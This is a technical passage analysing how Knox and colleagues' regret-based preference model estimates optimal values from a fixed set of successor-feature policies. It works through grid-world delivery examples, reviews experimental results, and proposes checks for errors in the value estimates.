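|---|---|---|
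| Short road | 45 | −1 − 1 + 45 = 43 |
| Long road | −1 − 1 + 44 = 42 | 44 |
| Leave | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 |
| Highest (Q̃) | 45 | 44 |

The highest value at the junction is 45, so Ṽ is 45. The first move on the short road has a regret of 45 − 45 = 0, and the first move on the long road has a regret of 45 − 44 = 1. The logistic formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, that a person prefers a clip of the first move on the short road to a clip of the first move on the long road. An exact solution of the task gives the same numbers.

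Raising the penalty for brick to 3 reverses the prediction. The first moves on the short and long roads are now worth 43 and 44, so the regrets are 1 and 0 and the probability falls to 0.27. The set is still good enough because it also contains the best policy for these weights.

The policy that leaves the map has a value of −1 and is never the best under the true rewards, but it matters when the optimiser tries a very different reward function. If a delivery were worth −50, the two roads to the goal would have values of −55 and −56, and leaving would be the best plan. The first move on either road would then have a regret of 2, because the van would have to come back before it could leave, and the model would predict no preference between the two moves. So, as in the street example, the set also needs policies that do well under wrong reward functions.

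### What generalized policy improvement adds

Barreto and colleagues also showed how an agent can act better than any policy in its set. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value under any of the policies. They call this generalized policy improvement. If the successor features are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well as every policy in the set, whatever state it starts from.

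If the agent takes the action with the highest value and then follows the policy that value came from, it gets exactly that value, and no policy in the set does better from that state. If it checks the table again in the next state, it switches only when another action's value is at least as high, so switching can't make it worse off. The same holds at every later step.

A two-stage trip shows how much this can gain. In each stage, the van can take a fast road with a reward of −2 or a slow road with a reward of −5, and the delivery gives a reward of 50. Policy A takes the fast road and then the slow one. Policy B takes the slow road and then the fast one. Both policies have a value of 43 at the start, while the best trip has a value of 46. The table contains 46, because taking the fast road first and then following B gives −2 + 48 = 46. An agent that uses generalized policy improvement therefore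 takes the fast road twice, although neither policy does.

Knox and colleagues describe their method as an application of this idea, but it uses only the first half. They look up the highest values but don't calculate how the combined policy would perform. In general, the highest values come from different policies, and the combined policy may earn more than those values. Finding out how much more would require evaluating a new policy for each set of candidate weights, which is close to the repeated computation they set out to avoid.

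The estimates can therefore also be inconsistent. At the start of the two-stage trip, Ṽ is 43, because neither policy achieves more, but Q̃ for the fast road is 46. The estimated regret is 43 − 46 = −3, although true regret is never negative. Replacing Ṽ with the highest Q̃ in that state, 46, would give a regret of zero.

In general, estimated regret is one lower bound minus another, so it can be too high or too low. In tasks without chance, the errors have a simple form. Each action leads to a single next state s′, so every policy's value for the action is the same immediate reward plus its own value at s′. The highest of these is the reward plus Ṽ(s′). Over a segment, the estimates for the states in the middle cancel, just as the exact values do, apart from a small effect of the discount. What remains is

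estimated regret − true regret = shortfall at the end of the segment − shortfall at the start

A policy set with the same shortfall in every state therefore causes no error in these predictions. Errors arise when the set has good policies for finishing from some states but not from others. In the two-stage trip, the shortfall is 3 at the start and 0 at the halfway point, which gives the error of −3.

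Barreto and colleagues tested their use of the idea in a simulated building with four rooms, where the rewards for picking up objects changed 250 times, once every 20,000 steps. Their agent earned more than twice the average return of a rival method that also reused old policies. But it learned a new policy for each task and added it to the set, whereas Knox and colleagues fixed their set at the beginning.

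### A smooth version of the maximum

The optimiser needs the slope of the loss at the current weights, but the highest of several values has a sharp corner wherever the lead passes from one policy to another, and its slope is undefined there. Knox and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with an average that gives nearly all its weight to the leading policy. They call the weights a softmax, and the usual softmax formula is

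weight of policy i = exp(V^πᵢ(s) / T) / [exp(V^π₁(s) / T) + … + exp(V^πₙ(s) / T)]

Ṽ(s) = the sum over policies of (weight of policy i) × V^πᵢ(s)

They treat Q̃ the same way. The temperature T controls how close the average is to the maximum. The values at the junction are 45, 44 and −1. A temperature of 1 gives them weights of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0, and an average of 44.73. At the temperature they used, 0.001, the average is 45 to hundreds of decimal places.

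Knox and colleagues print a different formula, which raises each value to the power 1/T instead of using an exponential. This is almost certainly a misprint, because it fails whenever values are negative. With T = 0.001 the power is 1,000, which is even, so minus signs disappear. If a delivery is worth −50, the junction values are −55, −56 and −1. Of these, −56 has by far the largest thousandth power, so the formula would give the most weight to the worst policy in the set. Elsewhere in the same work, Knox and colleagues write the softmax over two segments with exponentials. Hatgis-Kessell's honours thesis, *A New Model of Human Preferences for Learning Reward Functions*, describes the same algorithm as replacing the maximum with a softmax at a low temperature, which fits the exponential form.

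An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the smooth estimates are still lower bounds. They fall below the maximum over the policies by at most T times the natural logarithm of the number of policies. For 70 policies and T = 0.001, that is about 0.004, far less than the penalty for a single move. Nearly all of any shortfall from the optimal values therefore comes from the choice of policies. But T, the temperature, has the same units as reward, so a temperature of 0.001 would give a poor approximation of the maximum in a task whose rewards were a thousand times smaller.

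### The algorithm line by line

With these pieces in place, the procedure that Knox and colleagues call Algorithm 1 is short:

1. Take a set of policies as input.
2. Start with an empty store of successor features.
3. For each policy in the set:
4. compute its successor features for every state and action, and for every state;
5. add the state-action features to one list;
6. add the state features to another list.
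7. End the loop.
8. Repeat:
9. adjust the weights w to lower the loss, using the two lists to estimate regret;
10. until a stopping criterion is met.
11. Return w.

Lines 1 to 7 use no human answers. They depend only on how the environment works, the features and the chosen policies, so one store could serve any number of people with different preferences about the same task. The policies can come from any source. Line 4 requires knowledge of the environment, because computing successor features means knowing which states each policy leads to. Knox and colleagues could compute them from the rules of the delivery grid task, but elsewhere an algorithm would have to learn them from experience.

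The algorithm learns the weights in line 9. It uses the current weights to compute the value of every stored policy in each state of each segment, then combines these values into Ṽ and Q̃. The estimated regret of a segment is the sum of Ṽ(sₜ) − Q̃(sₜ, aₜ) over its moves. The rest of the fitting is the same as with exact regret.

One step at the junction shows how an answer changes the weights. Suppose a person prefers the first move on the short road to the first move on the long road. Both clips start in the same state, so Ṽ cancels and the difference between their scores is

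(1, 2, 1) · w − (6, 0, 1) · w = 2 × (brick weight) − 5 × (plain weight)

With weights of −2 and −1 this is −4 + 5 = 1, as before. The optimiser can make the person's answer more probable by raising the brick weight or lowering the plain weight. Changing the plain weight has more effect, because the roads differ by five plain moves but only two brick moves. A simple gradient step with a step size of 0.1 changes the plain weight from −1 to −1.13 and the brick weight from −2 to −1.95, which raises the predicted probability of the answer from 0.73 to 0.86. The delivery weight doesn't change, because both roads end in a delivery and the comparison gives no information about its worth.

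This calculation uses the counts of whichever policy currently has the highest value for each move. If the weights change enough that another policy has the highest value, the next step uses that policy's counts instead. A fixed set of policies can therefore track the optimum as the candidate reward changes, as long as the set contains the new best policy.

Knox and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.5. They entered each human comparison twice, once in each order, so that the algorithm could not learn a bias towards the first or second segment. They chose the learning rate, the temperature and the number of passes by testing values on computer-generated preferences for the same delivery task, first without noise and then with it, so the settings were already suited to this grid and its scale of rewards.

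Training stopped after a fixed number of passes over the data (line 10). During those passes the loss repeatedly fell to a low level and then jumped up again, and Knox and colleagues did not fully understand why. They therefore returned the weights with the lowest loss at any point in training instead of the final ones (line 11). This is reasonable with six weights, where they saw no sign of overfitting. With many more weights, they note, one should choose the stopping point using separate data.

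The learned weights need not match any reward function used to produce the policies, and the final policy need not come from the set. Knox and colleagues used value iteration to solve the task from scratch under the learned reward, then judged the resulting policy by the true reward. The van can therefore drive better than it would under any policy in the set. The set limits only how accurately the algorithm can interpret people's answers.

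### How the authors built their set

A grid of 100 cells with four actions allows up to 4¹⁰⁰ policies that always take the same action in the same cell, or about 10⁶⁰. Most of them are bad under every reward function anyone would consider. Knox and colleagues looked for useful ones by inventing reward functions and solving each of them:

1. Draw each of the six weights at random from nine values: −50, −10, −2, −1, 0, 1, 5, 10 and 50.
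2. Use value iteration to find the best policy for these weights, and compute its successor features.
3. Keep the policy if it differs from all those found so far.
4. Stop after 300 draws in a row have produced nothing new.

When several actions are equally good, the policy chooses among them with equal probability. This gives each reward function a single best policy, so repeats are easy to check for. Many reward functions lead to the same policy, because most small changes to a single weight don't affect the best routes.

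The nine values allow 531,441 combinations, and the search stops long before trying them all. The stopping rule still gives some assurance, because if one draw in a hundred led to a new policy, a given run of 300 draws would have only about a 5% chance of finding none. The search therefore probably missed only policies that random draws seldom produce.

That assurance applies only to weights drawn in the same way. The optimiser follows the loss and can reach any real-valued weights, such as −1.7 for brick and −1.1 for plain. Some routes may be best only within a narrow range of weight ratios that the nine values never produce. If people's answers push the weights into such a range, the search's long run of repeats is weak evidence that the set contains the best route.

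All six rewards in the delivery task are among the nine values, so the search could have drawn the true reward function by chance. More often, it would find the right policy through a different reward function with the same best routes. Knox and colleagues therefore computed the best policy for the true reward and removed every match from the set, reasoning that people would be unlikely to have the ideal policy in advance in a real application. This left 70 policies for the delivery task.

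The removal makes the test fairer, but it is unclear exactly which policies they removed. They say they removed policies matching the best policy for the true reward, and then describe this as removing all policies that were optimal for it. These can differ when there are ties. Suppose two routes are equally good under the true reward. The policy they matched against chooses between them at random, while a policy found through another reward function might always take the first. The second policy is also optimal, but a check for exact matches would leave it in the set.

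Even a set with no optimal policy can give exact estimates under the true reward. Di Ventura and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that some error is unavoidable unless the set contains an optimal policy for the reward in question. Suppose the best routes never cross between the northern and southern halves of the map. One policy takes the best route from every northern cell but performs poorly in the south, and another does the reverse. Neither is optimal, but in every cell one of them achieves V*, and the estimator takes the higher value in each cell. How much harder the removal made the task therefore depends on how well the other 70 policies together covered the same routes.

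## What the method gained and what it cost in tests

With a policy set made from random reward functions, the regret model learned rewards that led to good driving on small grids. It usually needed fewer answers than the partial-return model. But Knox and colleagues never measured how much this success depended on the choice of policies.

### Scoring a learned reward function

Knox and colleagues judged each learned reward function by the true return of the policy it produced, averaged over every cell where the van can start. They did not compare the learned weights with the true ones, which would be misleading because quite different weights can lead to the same routes.

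To compare grids with different rewards, they put this average on a common scale:

normalised return = (V^π − V^random) / (V* − V^random)

An optimal policy scores 1, and a policy that picks every action at random scores 0. If the best policy averages 40 and random driving averages −60, a policy that averages 32 scores (32 + 60)/(40 + 60), or 0.92. Anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal. Knox and colleagues print V* alone in the denominator, but then an optimal policy would score 1 only if random driving averaged zero. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues print the formula above for the same measure.

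The scale has no lower limit. With γ = 0.999, a van that drives back and forth forever on ordinary road has a value of about −1,000, far lower than the value for hitting a sheep.

### Computer-generated answers

For the largest test, Knox and colleagues made 100 random versions of the delivery task, on grids from 5 to 10 cells high and 3 to 15 cells wide. They used each preference model to label its own training data, then fitted a reward function with the same model. The two training sets contained the same pairs of three-move segments and differed only in their labels. The test therefore shows how well each model would work if people's preferences followed it perfectly.

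| Number of preferences | Near-optimal with regret (of 100 tasks) | Near-optimal with partial return | Only regret succeeded | Only partial return succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 | 26 | 12 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 | 17 | 7 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 | 18 | 8 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 | 14 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 | 8 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 | 8 | 3 |

The regret model did as well with 100 preferences as the partial return model did with 1,000. Three preferences were enough in about half of the grids, even though they can't determine all the weights, so many of the tasks must have been easy.

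The researchers ran the test with noiseless and with noisy labels, at seven dataset sizes each. The regret model had significantly higher normalised returns in 12 of these 14 comparisons (p < 0.05), and the two exceptions used only three preferences. The counts of near-optimal tasks are weaker evidence at the largest size, 3,000 preferences, where the models differed on only 11 tasks, which split 8 to 3. Eleven fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly 23% of the time.

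These results also give some indirect evidence about the policy set. The labels came from exact regret, but the algorithm fitted them with estimated values. Large errors in those estimates in most tasks would have made 97 successes very unlikely. Some of the grids also had a reward of −5, which is not among the nine values the researchers drew from to build their policy sets, so the search could not have found the exact true reward there.

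A few tasks still failed. The number of successes stayed between 95 and 97 from 300 preferences upwards, so a shortage of preferences is probably not the main reason for the remaining failures. The estimated values may have been too low in the wrong places, or the optimiser may have stopped at poor weights. Knox and colleagues did not investigate which.

A smaller test with random outcomes used ten 5 × 5 grids, with 3,000 pairs of segments for each. The van could end the episode at a safe cell for a reward of 50, or at a risky cell that gave one of two rewards with equal probability. The regret model performed near-optimally in all ten grids under every condition, with or without noise in the labels.

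| Risky cell pays | Average | Better ending | Partial return, noiseless labels | Partial return, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −50 | −24.5 | safe | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 1,000 or −50 | 475 | risky | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 or −1 | 49.5 | almost equal | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 or −1,000 | −450 | safe | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Partial return worked well in the first row, where both risky outcomes are worse than the safe one, and in the third, where a wrong choice makes little difference. The second and fourth rows have the same problem as the gamble between 11 and −10, because the outcomes rank in the same order although the best plans are opposite. The outcomes are at least 50 apart, so noise could hardly have revealed the difference. The ten successes in the last row are probably due to where the optimiser happened to stop.

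Regret's advantage also depends on segment length. On 30 grids, Knox and colleagues tried lengths from 1 to 20 moves. Partial return performed better with longer segments, especially with noiseless labels, where the mean rank correlation between length and performance was 0.80. The regret model's performance changed much less. At 20 moves, the two performed about equally with noiseless labels, and partial return was sometimes slightly better. This makes sense because a long segment includes more of what follows from an early move, leaving less for V* to add.

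### People's answers

The human data consist of 1,812 preferences about a single grid. Knox and colleagues split them at random into training sets of equal size, learned a reward function from each set, and compared the two models on each set.

| Preferences in each set | Number of sets | Which model reached near-optimal driving? | p-value for the difference in returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,812 | 1 | both | not tested |
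| 906 | 2 | both, every time | not tested |
| about 362 | 5 | both, every time | 0.043 |
| about 181 | 10 | both, every time | 0.028 |
| about 91 | 20 | regret more often | 0.007 |
| about 36 | 50 | regret more often | 0.003 |
| about 18 | 100 | regret more often | 0.076 |

With a few hundred answers, either model was good enough for this grid, with returns above 0.9. The regret model's returns were still nearly always higher, but the difference in driving was small. Its main benefit was that it needed fewer answers.

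The p-value of 0.043 for five sets is slightly too low. The regret model won in all five, and if each model were equally likely to win a set, the exact probability that either one would win all five is 2/32, or 0.0625. The p-values for 20 and 50 sets are much stronger evidence, though all the sets came from the same 50 people and the same map.

A model that predicts preferences better does not necessarily learn better rewards. The model with three fitted weights had the lowest prediction loss on the human data, but the regret model learned rewards that were as good or better at every training-set size. The regret model also matched or beat a model that scores a segment by its partial return plus the optimal value of its last state.

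To test whether the rewards learned from people's answers also work on maps that nobody has labelled, Knox and colleagues used them to solve 100 other grids with the same true rewards. The regret model did better with 5, 20 and 50 training sets, and the models performed similarly at the other sizes. With 5 and 20 sets, the partial return model fell short of near-optimal driving about twice as often as the regret model. However, none of the differences in average return was significant (p > 0.2 at every size), and the researchers did not conclude that the regret model was better here.

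### A score of −12.7

Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in two stages, and the most dramatic result comes from the first stage alone. With those 1,437 answers, the regret model scored 0.999 and the partial return model scored −12.7.

In the first-stage data, the two segments in a pair always had the same number of moves before the episode ended. Adding a constant to the reward for every move therefore did not change the difference between their partial returns, and the fitted rewards could give a higher return for driving forever.

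The score fits that explanation. Suppose the best policy averages 40 and random driving averages −36. A van that shuttles forever and gets −1,000 would then score (−1,000 + 36) / (40 + 36) = −12.7.

To fix this, the researchers took segments that reached the destination or a sheep and made copies that started one or two moves later. They filled the end of each copy with empty moves worth nothing, then asked people to compare it with the original. When the researchers removed only these early-ending segments from the full dataset, the scores went back to exactly −12.7 and 0.999.

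These two numbers therefore don't measure the general difference between the models. They come from a task where episodes can vary in length and from data that lack one kind of comparison. The problem does not arise in a task of fixed length, and a developer who knows about it can add the missing pairs. With those pairs added, both models learned near-optimal driving from the full human dataset.

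Still, the gap can easily occur by accident. In some of their later experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built segments from random actions, which they considered more realistic than choosing pairs by hand. Partial return again often failed to produce near-optimal driving, even when people had been trained to judge by it. The researchers then added 50 pairs in which one segment reached the destination early and the other did not end. With these pairs, partial return succeeded more often at every training-set size, while the results for regret hardly changed. They labelled the extra pairs using the true reward function, but a real project would need people to label them.

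### Answers that follow the other model

The regret model has a disadvantage if people do not judge by regret. Knox and colleagues swapped the labels in their 100 random grids, so that the regret model learned from partial-return labels and the partial-return model from regret labels. Both models did worse than with their own labels, but the regret model's performance fell more. This agrees with Marklund and Van Roy's theoretical finding that assuming regret can lead to the wrong goal if people judge by partial return, even with unlimited answers.

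Knox and colleagues do not find this worrying, because the people in their study did not seem to judge by partial return. They did not follow regret exactly either, giving the start of a segment only about half the importance the regret model predicts. The model still learned well from their answers, so it can tolerate a deviation of that size. It would be a poor choice for a project that tells people to add up the rewards they see and ignore what comes next.

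### Computing time, unstable training and features

Knox and colleagues report that learning with regret is slower but don't give times. It is slower because scoring each segment takes more arithmetic. To score a three-move segment by partial return, the algorithm adds up its features and multiplies them by the weights once. With 70 policies, regret requires 70 state values and 70 action values for each of the three moves, or 420 such multiplications. The researchers used 5,000 passes over the data for regret and 30,000 for partial return, so by a rough count regret took about 70 times as much of this arithmetic in total. Regret also required computing the successor features beforehand.

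On a small grid, needing fewer answers is worth the extra computation. The human study cost $2,145, or about $1.18 for each preference the researchers kept, whereas a computer can do millions of these multiplications in a second. The extra computation might not be worthwhile in a task where computing each policy's successor features takes days.

Training was also less stable, with repeated spikes that may be partly due to the shape of the loss. When the reward is a weighted sum, fitting it with partial return is logistic regression, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The regret loss can have several such minima, and its slope changes abruptly when a different policy becomes the best in the set. The learning rate of 0.5 also allows large steps. On a grid where an ordinary move subtracts 1 from the return, changing a weight by half a unit can change the best route.

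Keeping the weights with the lowest loss prevents a late spike in the loss from ruining the result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also did this with their new data. However, it does not ensure that the optimiser has found the best weights, and it does not detect errors in the estimated values.

The tests were also easy in one respect, because the algorithm received the exact features that determine the true reward and only had to find a handful of weights. If the features were unknown, the algorithm would have to learn them too, and any errors would affect both the reward function and the successor features of every stored policy.

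### What nobody varied

In their experiments, Knox and colleagues did not vary the size or make-up of the policy set while keeping the task the same. They did not try 10 policies instead of 70, choose the policies in another way, or put the optimal policy back to see how much its removal had mattered. They also did not compare the estimator with exact regret, which they could have computed on a 100-cell grid by solving the task again for every candidate reward. That comparison would have shown how much the approximation hurt the results.

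The later human experiments do not fill this gap. For the delivery task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reused the successor features that Knox and colleagues had computed, so their results are a useful check with new people but cover only the same policies on the same map.

Knox and colleagues did not test the method with deep learning either, leaving that to future work. Researchers have since applied regret to larger models, but without a fixed policy set. For example, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a regret-based score to update a language model directly from preferences. *SP3O* (2026) also learns without a reward model, using segment preferences, but it moves away from regret on the grounds that regret requires people to understand how the whole environment works. Its preference model requires them to understand only what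 happens under the policy they are judging. Neither method estimates optimal values from stored policies, so their results don't show how well that estimator would work in a large task.

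## How the value estimates go wrong and how to notice

A poor policy set can still predict people's preferences well, because some errors in the estimated values cancel. Whether they cancel depends on how the value shortfall, d(s) = V*(s) − Ṽ(s), varies from state to state.

### From a shortfall to a wrong prediction

In a task without chance or discounting, with exact successor features and a plain maximum instead of the softmax, the shortfalls in the middle of a segment of n moves cancel and only those at its two ends remain:

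estimated regret(σ) = regret(σ) + d(sₙ) − d(s₀)

If each move's regret is also discounted, the last state's shortfall is multiplied by γⁿ, which is 0.997 for three moves at γ = 0.999.

A segment looks worse than it is if the stored policies do badly from its last state, and better than it is if they do badly from its first state.

If the value estimates are too low by the same amount in every state, the errors cancel when regret is calculated, except in segments that finish the episode. The value after the end is zero for every policy, so there is no error there to cancel the one at the start of the segment. If the estimates are 20 too low in every state before the end, a segment in which the agent gives up early, with a true regret of 10, gets an estimated regret of −10. A segment in which it wastes two moves and carries on keeps its true regret of 2. The model would then predict that people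 prefer the segment in which the agent gives up.

When both segments start in the same state, their starting shortfalls cancel, so any error in the comparison comes only from the shortfalls at their final states. The prediction reverses if the better segment's final shortfall exceeds the other's by more than the true difference in regret.

The average size of the value errors is therefore a poor measure of the harm they do. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, proves a related result about choosing actions. For policies close to a reference policy, the return lost through wrong action values depends mainly on the error in the advantages, so adding the same error to every action's value in a state barely reduces the return.

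Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, saw something similar when they tested four methods on a 3-by-4 grid with 620 combinations of step cost and slipperiness. The method with the largest mean error in its action values, 0.263, still chose the best action in 91.3% of states. Another method had half the error, 0.131, but chose the best action in only 86.7% of states.

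Random transitions add an error that the formula leaves out. Suppose a tunnel is equally likely to bring the van out in the north or the south of a map, and the best route from either exit is worth 40. One stored policy gets 40 from the northern exit and 20 from the southern one, and another does the reverse. The estimates for both exits are exact, but each policy averages 30 over the two. Entering the tunnel subtracts 1, so its estimated value is 29 instead of 39. If both policies take an ordinary road worth 35 instead, the estimated regrets are 6 for the tunnel and 0 for the road, while the true regrets are 0 and 4.

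### The junction with a road missing

Removing one policy from the three-road example can reverse a prediction. The short road has one plain move (−1) and two brick moves (−2 each), the long road has six plain moves, and both end with a delivery worth 50. Suppose we remove the policy for the short road, so the set contains only the policies for the long road and for leaving the map.

The best stored value at the junction is now 44 instead of 45. After a first move on the short road, the best any stored policy can do is turn back and take the long road, for a total of −1 − 1 + 44 = 42.

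| | All three policies | Without the short-road policy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value of the junction | 45 | 44 |
| Estimated regret of the first move on the short road | 0 | 2 |
| Estimated regret of the first move on the long road | 1 | 0 |
| Probability that a person prefers the short-road clip | 0.73 | 0.12 |

The shortfall is 1 at the junction, 3 after one move down the short road, and 0 after one move down the long road. The formula gives an error of 3 − 1 = 2 for the first clip and 0 − 1 = −1 for the second, as in the table.

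A wrong prediction under the true reward would matter less if the optimiser could still find that reward. But the two clips now differ only by a detour of two plain moves, since the stored policy takes the long road in both cases:

P(short road preferred) = logistic(2 × plain weight)

The brick weight drops out of this comparison, so the algorithm can't learn how much people mind brick from any number of answers about this pair. People who follow the regret model choose the short-road clip 73% of the time. To match that, the algorithm needs a plain weight of +0.5, which rewards the van for continuing to drive. A van trained on this reward would drive back and forth forever, even though the people were choosing the quicker delivery.

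Other comparisons would pull the weight back. Suppose people also compare driving forwards with turning back halfway along the long road. Turning back wastes two moves, so they choose the forward clip 88% of the time, which fits a plain weight of −1. With equal numbers of both comparisons, the best compromise is a plain weight of −0.15. The average loss is then 0.68, hardly better than the 0.69 from guessing. With exact values, it could be 0.47.

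Even then, the van's choice of road depends on chance. With the delivery weight held at 50, neither comparison affects the brick weight, so it stays wherever the optimiser started it. The trained van takes the short road if the brick weight started at 0, but takes the long road if it started at −2, the correct value, because two brick moves then reduce the total reward far more than five extra plain moves do.

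Knox and colleagues' 70 policies are unlikely to have a gap this wide, because their results on the random grids would have been much worse if such gaps were common. A subtler gap has the same effect on a smaller scale. If the best route under some candidate reward is missing, the algorithm fits the clips using the features of the next-best stored route.

### Regret below zero

At the fitted plain weight of +0.5, taking the long road from the junction is worth 6 × 0.5 + 50 = 53. Starting down the short road, turning back and then taking the long road is worth 54, because the detour adds two moves worth +0.5 each. The estimated regret of the first move on the short road is therefore 53 − 54 = −1.

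The identifiability proof relies on true regret never being negative, so that only optimal segments can rank highest. When estimated regret can be negative, segments can rank highest merely because they start where the stored policies do badly. The fitted reward can then reproduce every observed choice and still have different optimal policies from the true reward.

A negative estimate is a useful warning. It means that taking one particular action and then following a stored policy does better than following any stored policy from the start. The optimal value is at least as high as the value of doing this, so an estimate of −1 means that the best stored policy falls short of the optimal value by at least 1 in that state.

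In a deterministic task, the converse also holds if one checks every state and action. If no estimated regret is negative, no action followed by a stored policy improves on the best stored policy, so a sweep of value iteration would leave every estimate unchanged. With a discount factor below 1, only the optimal values have this property, so the shortfall is zero everywhere.

Checking only the clips that people compared can miss errors in the value estimates. Under the true rewards, the two clips at the junction have estimated regrets of 2 and 0, and neither is a warning sign. But suppose the long-road policy turns the van back even from the last brick cell of the short road, one move from the goal. Its value there is −2 − 1 − 1 + 44 = 40, while driving into the goal gives 50, so the estimated regret of driving into the goal is −10, and a negative regret is a warning sign.

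This guarantee fails when chance is involved. In the tunnel example, the estimates at the entrance are 6 and 0, but the optimal value there is 4 higher than the estimate.

### A bound that says little here

One might hope to limit the shortfall in advance by including policies for enough different reward functions. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. Take a policy that is optimal for one reward function and use it under another. If the two rewards differ by at most δ on any single move, then

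loss from using the policy ≤ 2δ / (1 − γ)

The bound has a factor of 2 because the proof changes the reward function twice, once for the optimal value and once for the stored policy's value. A difference in reward of at most δ per move adds up to at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which is δ/(1 − γ), so each change shifts the value by at most that much. Since the estimator uses the best stored value, its shortfall in any state is at most the smallest such bound over the policies in the set.

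In the junction example, changing the brick reward from −2 to −3 gives δ = 1. The short-road policy is then worth 43 and the best policy is worth 44, so the loss is 1. With γ = 0.999, the bound on the loss is 2,000. This is about twice the gap between making a delivery and driving on ordinary road forever, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

The bound is loose here because it allows for the largest possible difference on every move forever, while the short road has only two brick moves. If both policies finish within H moves, the same argument gives a loss of at most 2Hδ, which is 14 for trips of up to seven moves. Multiplying every reward by ten also makes a reward function count as distant, although its optimal policies stay the same, so it makes sense to rescale the rewards to be as close as possible before measuring the difference.

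However, a small change in the reward can cause a large loss. The long-road policy is optimal when plain moves give −1 and brick moves −3. Raising the plain reward to +0.5 is a change of only 1.5, but it makes driving forever worth 0.5/0.001 = 500. The long road is worth about 53, so the shortfall is nearly 450. If every policy in the set finishes quickly, none of them does well under a candidate reward that favours endless driving, and an optimiser can reach such candidates during fitting.

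### Errors that more policies cannot fix

When successor features are learned from experience, the stored values themselves can be wrong. *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* (2023) describes how this error grows with the product of the successor-feature error and the size of the weights. If the stored count of brick moves is off by 0.1, the value is off by 0.2 with a brick weight of −2 and by 2 with a weight of −20. Consistent answers increase the size of the fitted weights, so the same error in the counts can produce a larger error in the value as the model's predictions become more confident.

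Taking a maximum makes this worse, because it favours policies whose values are overestimated. If 70 policies were equally good and their estimates had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate would be about 2.4 standard deviations too high on average. Barreto and colleagues recognise that an overestimated value can determine which action their agent takes. Their agent keeps updating the successor features of whichever policy supplies the maximum, but this requires new experience, which a store computed once doesn't include.

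If every stored value is within ε of the truth, their maximum is also within ε of the correct maximum. But regret subtracts one estimate from another on every move, so its error can reach 2ε per move. Exact values cancel in the middle of a segment, but separately learned estimates may not, so the error can reach 6ε over three moves. Barreto and colleagues' bound for an agent that acts on the estimates is much larger, 2ε/(1 − γ), because each wrong action can lead to further losses.

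Using stored successor features also assumes that the environment hasn't changed. Nikulski and colleagues extend the bound to tasks where actions have different effects from those in training. One term depends on the worst mismatch in the collection, because any stored policy might supply the maximum. This term grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), which is a billion at γ = 0.999, so this bound is also too loose to be useful at that discount.

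The softmax causes little error by comparison. It changes each value by at most about 0.004, and so changes the estimated regret of a three-move segment by at most 0.013. Over two segments, that changes the predicted probability by less than one percentage point.

Rewards that no weighted sum of the features can express cause a different problem. Someone might not mind brick or a roadblock alone but strongly dislike a roadblock on brick. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* adds a term to the bound for this:

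loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (misfit of the features + distance to the nearest stored reward + ε)

The misfit is the largest difference on any move between the true reward and the chosen weighted sum. The algorithm considers only weighted sums during fitting, so it can estimate each candidate's values correctly and still be unable to represent what the person wants. Adding policies reduces only the middle term. Reducing the misfit takes a new feature, such as one for roadblocks on brick.

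### Checking a policy set

The easiest check on a small grid is to count negative regrets under the learned reward across all state-action pairs. The delivery grid has at most 400 pairs, and the stored successor features are enough to compute their regrets. Differences below about 0.004 can come from the softmax and don't matter. A count of zero proves that the estimates are exact if the task involves no chance and the successor features are correct. This check is a proposal based on reasoning, and Knox and colleagues do not report such a count.

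The next step is to solve the task exactly under the learned reward and compare V* with Ṽ. Knox and colleagues already ran value iteration at this point to get the final policy, so the comparison would have taken very little extra computation. It is useful to compare the predicted preferences as well as the values, because a large shortfall in Ṽ is harmless if it is the same across states. At the junction with a plain weight of +0.5, the exact solution gives both first moves zero regret and therefore a preference probability of 0.5, while the estimator gives 0.73.

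This comparison is also a proposal, but Nemecek and Parr (2021) use a related idea in *Policy Caches with Successor Features*. They derive bounds on the best possible performance in a new task and use them to decide whether to reuse a stored policy or learn a new one. Such a bound can make it unnecessary to solve the new task exactly. For example, the optimal values at the junction are 45 for a brick reward of −2 and 44 for −3. No policy can do better on the average of two reward functions than the average of their optimal values, so for a brick reward of −2.5, V* is at most 44.5. The stored policies achieve 44, so they fall short of the optimum by at most 0.5.

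The learned reward can be wrong even when the value estimates under it are good. The estimates may be poor under the true reward, and this may have led the optimiser to settle on a different one. In tests with computer-generated answers, one can check this by computing the loss at the true weights with the stored policies. If it is lower than the loss at the learned weights, the optimiser has missed a better solution. If it is higher, and using exact values reverses the order, the policy set caused the error. This check would help to explain the few random grids on which the regret model failed even with thousands of preferences.

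If the exact solution reveals a policy missing from the set, one can add that policy and fit the reward again. Knox and colleagues suggest doing this repeatedly during learning, but did not test it. Refitting shows whether the first result depended on the missing policy. Adding the policy of endless driving to the junction set removes the false solution with a plain weight of +0.5. A detour now increases the return only if endless driving increases it even more, and endless driving is equally available after either first move. No weights can then give the short-road clip more than an even chance, so the loss on this pair stays at 0.69.

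Adding the new policy to the set exposes the problem without fixing it. If the optimiser stops at weights that still favour endless driving, solving the task again returns the policy just added, and the process settles without finding the short road. A stable result is therefore good evidence only if the model also predicts people's answers well.

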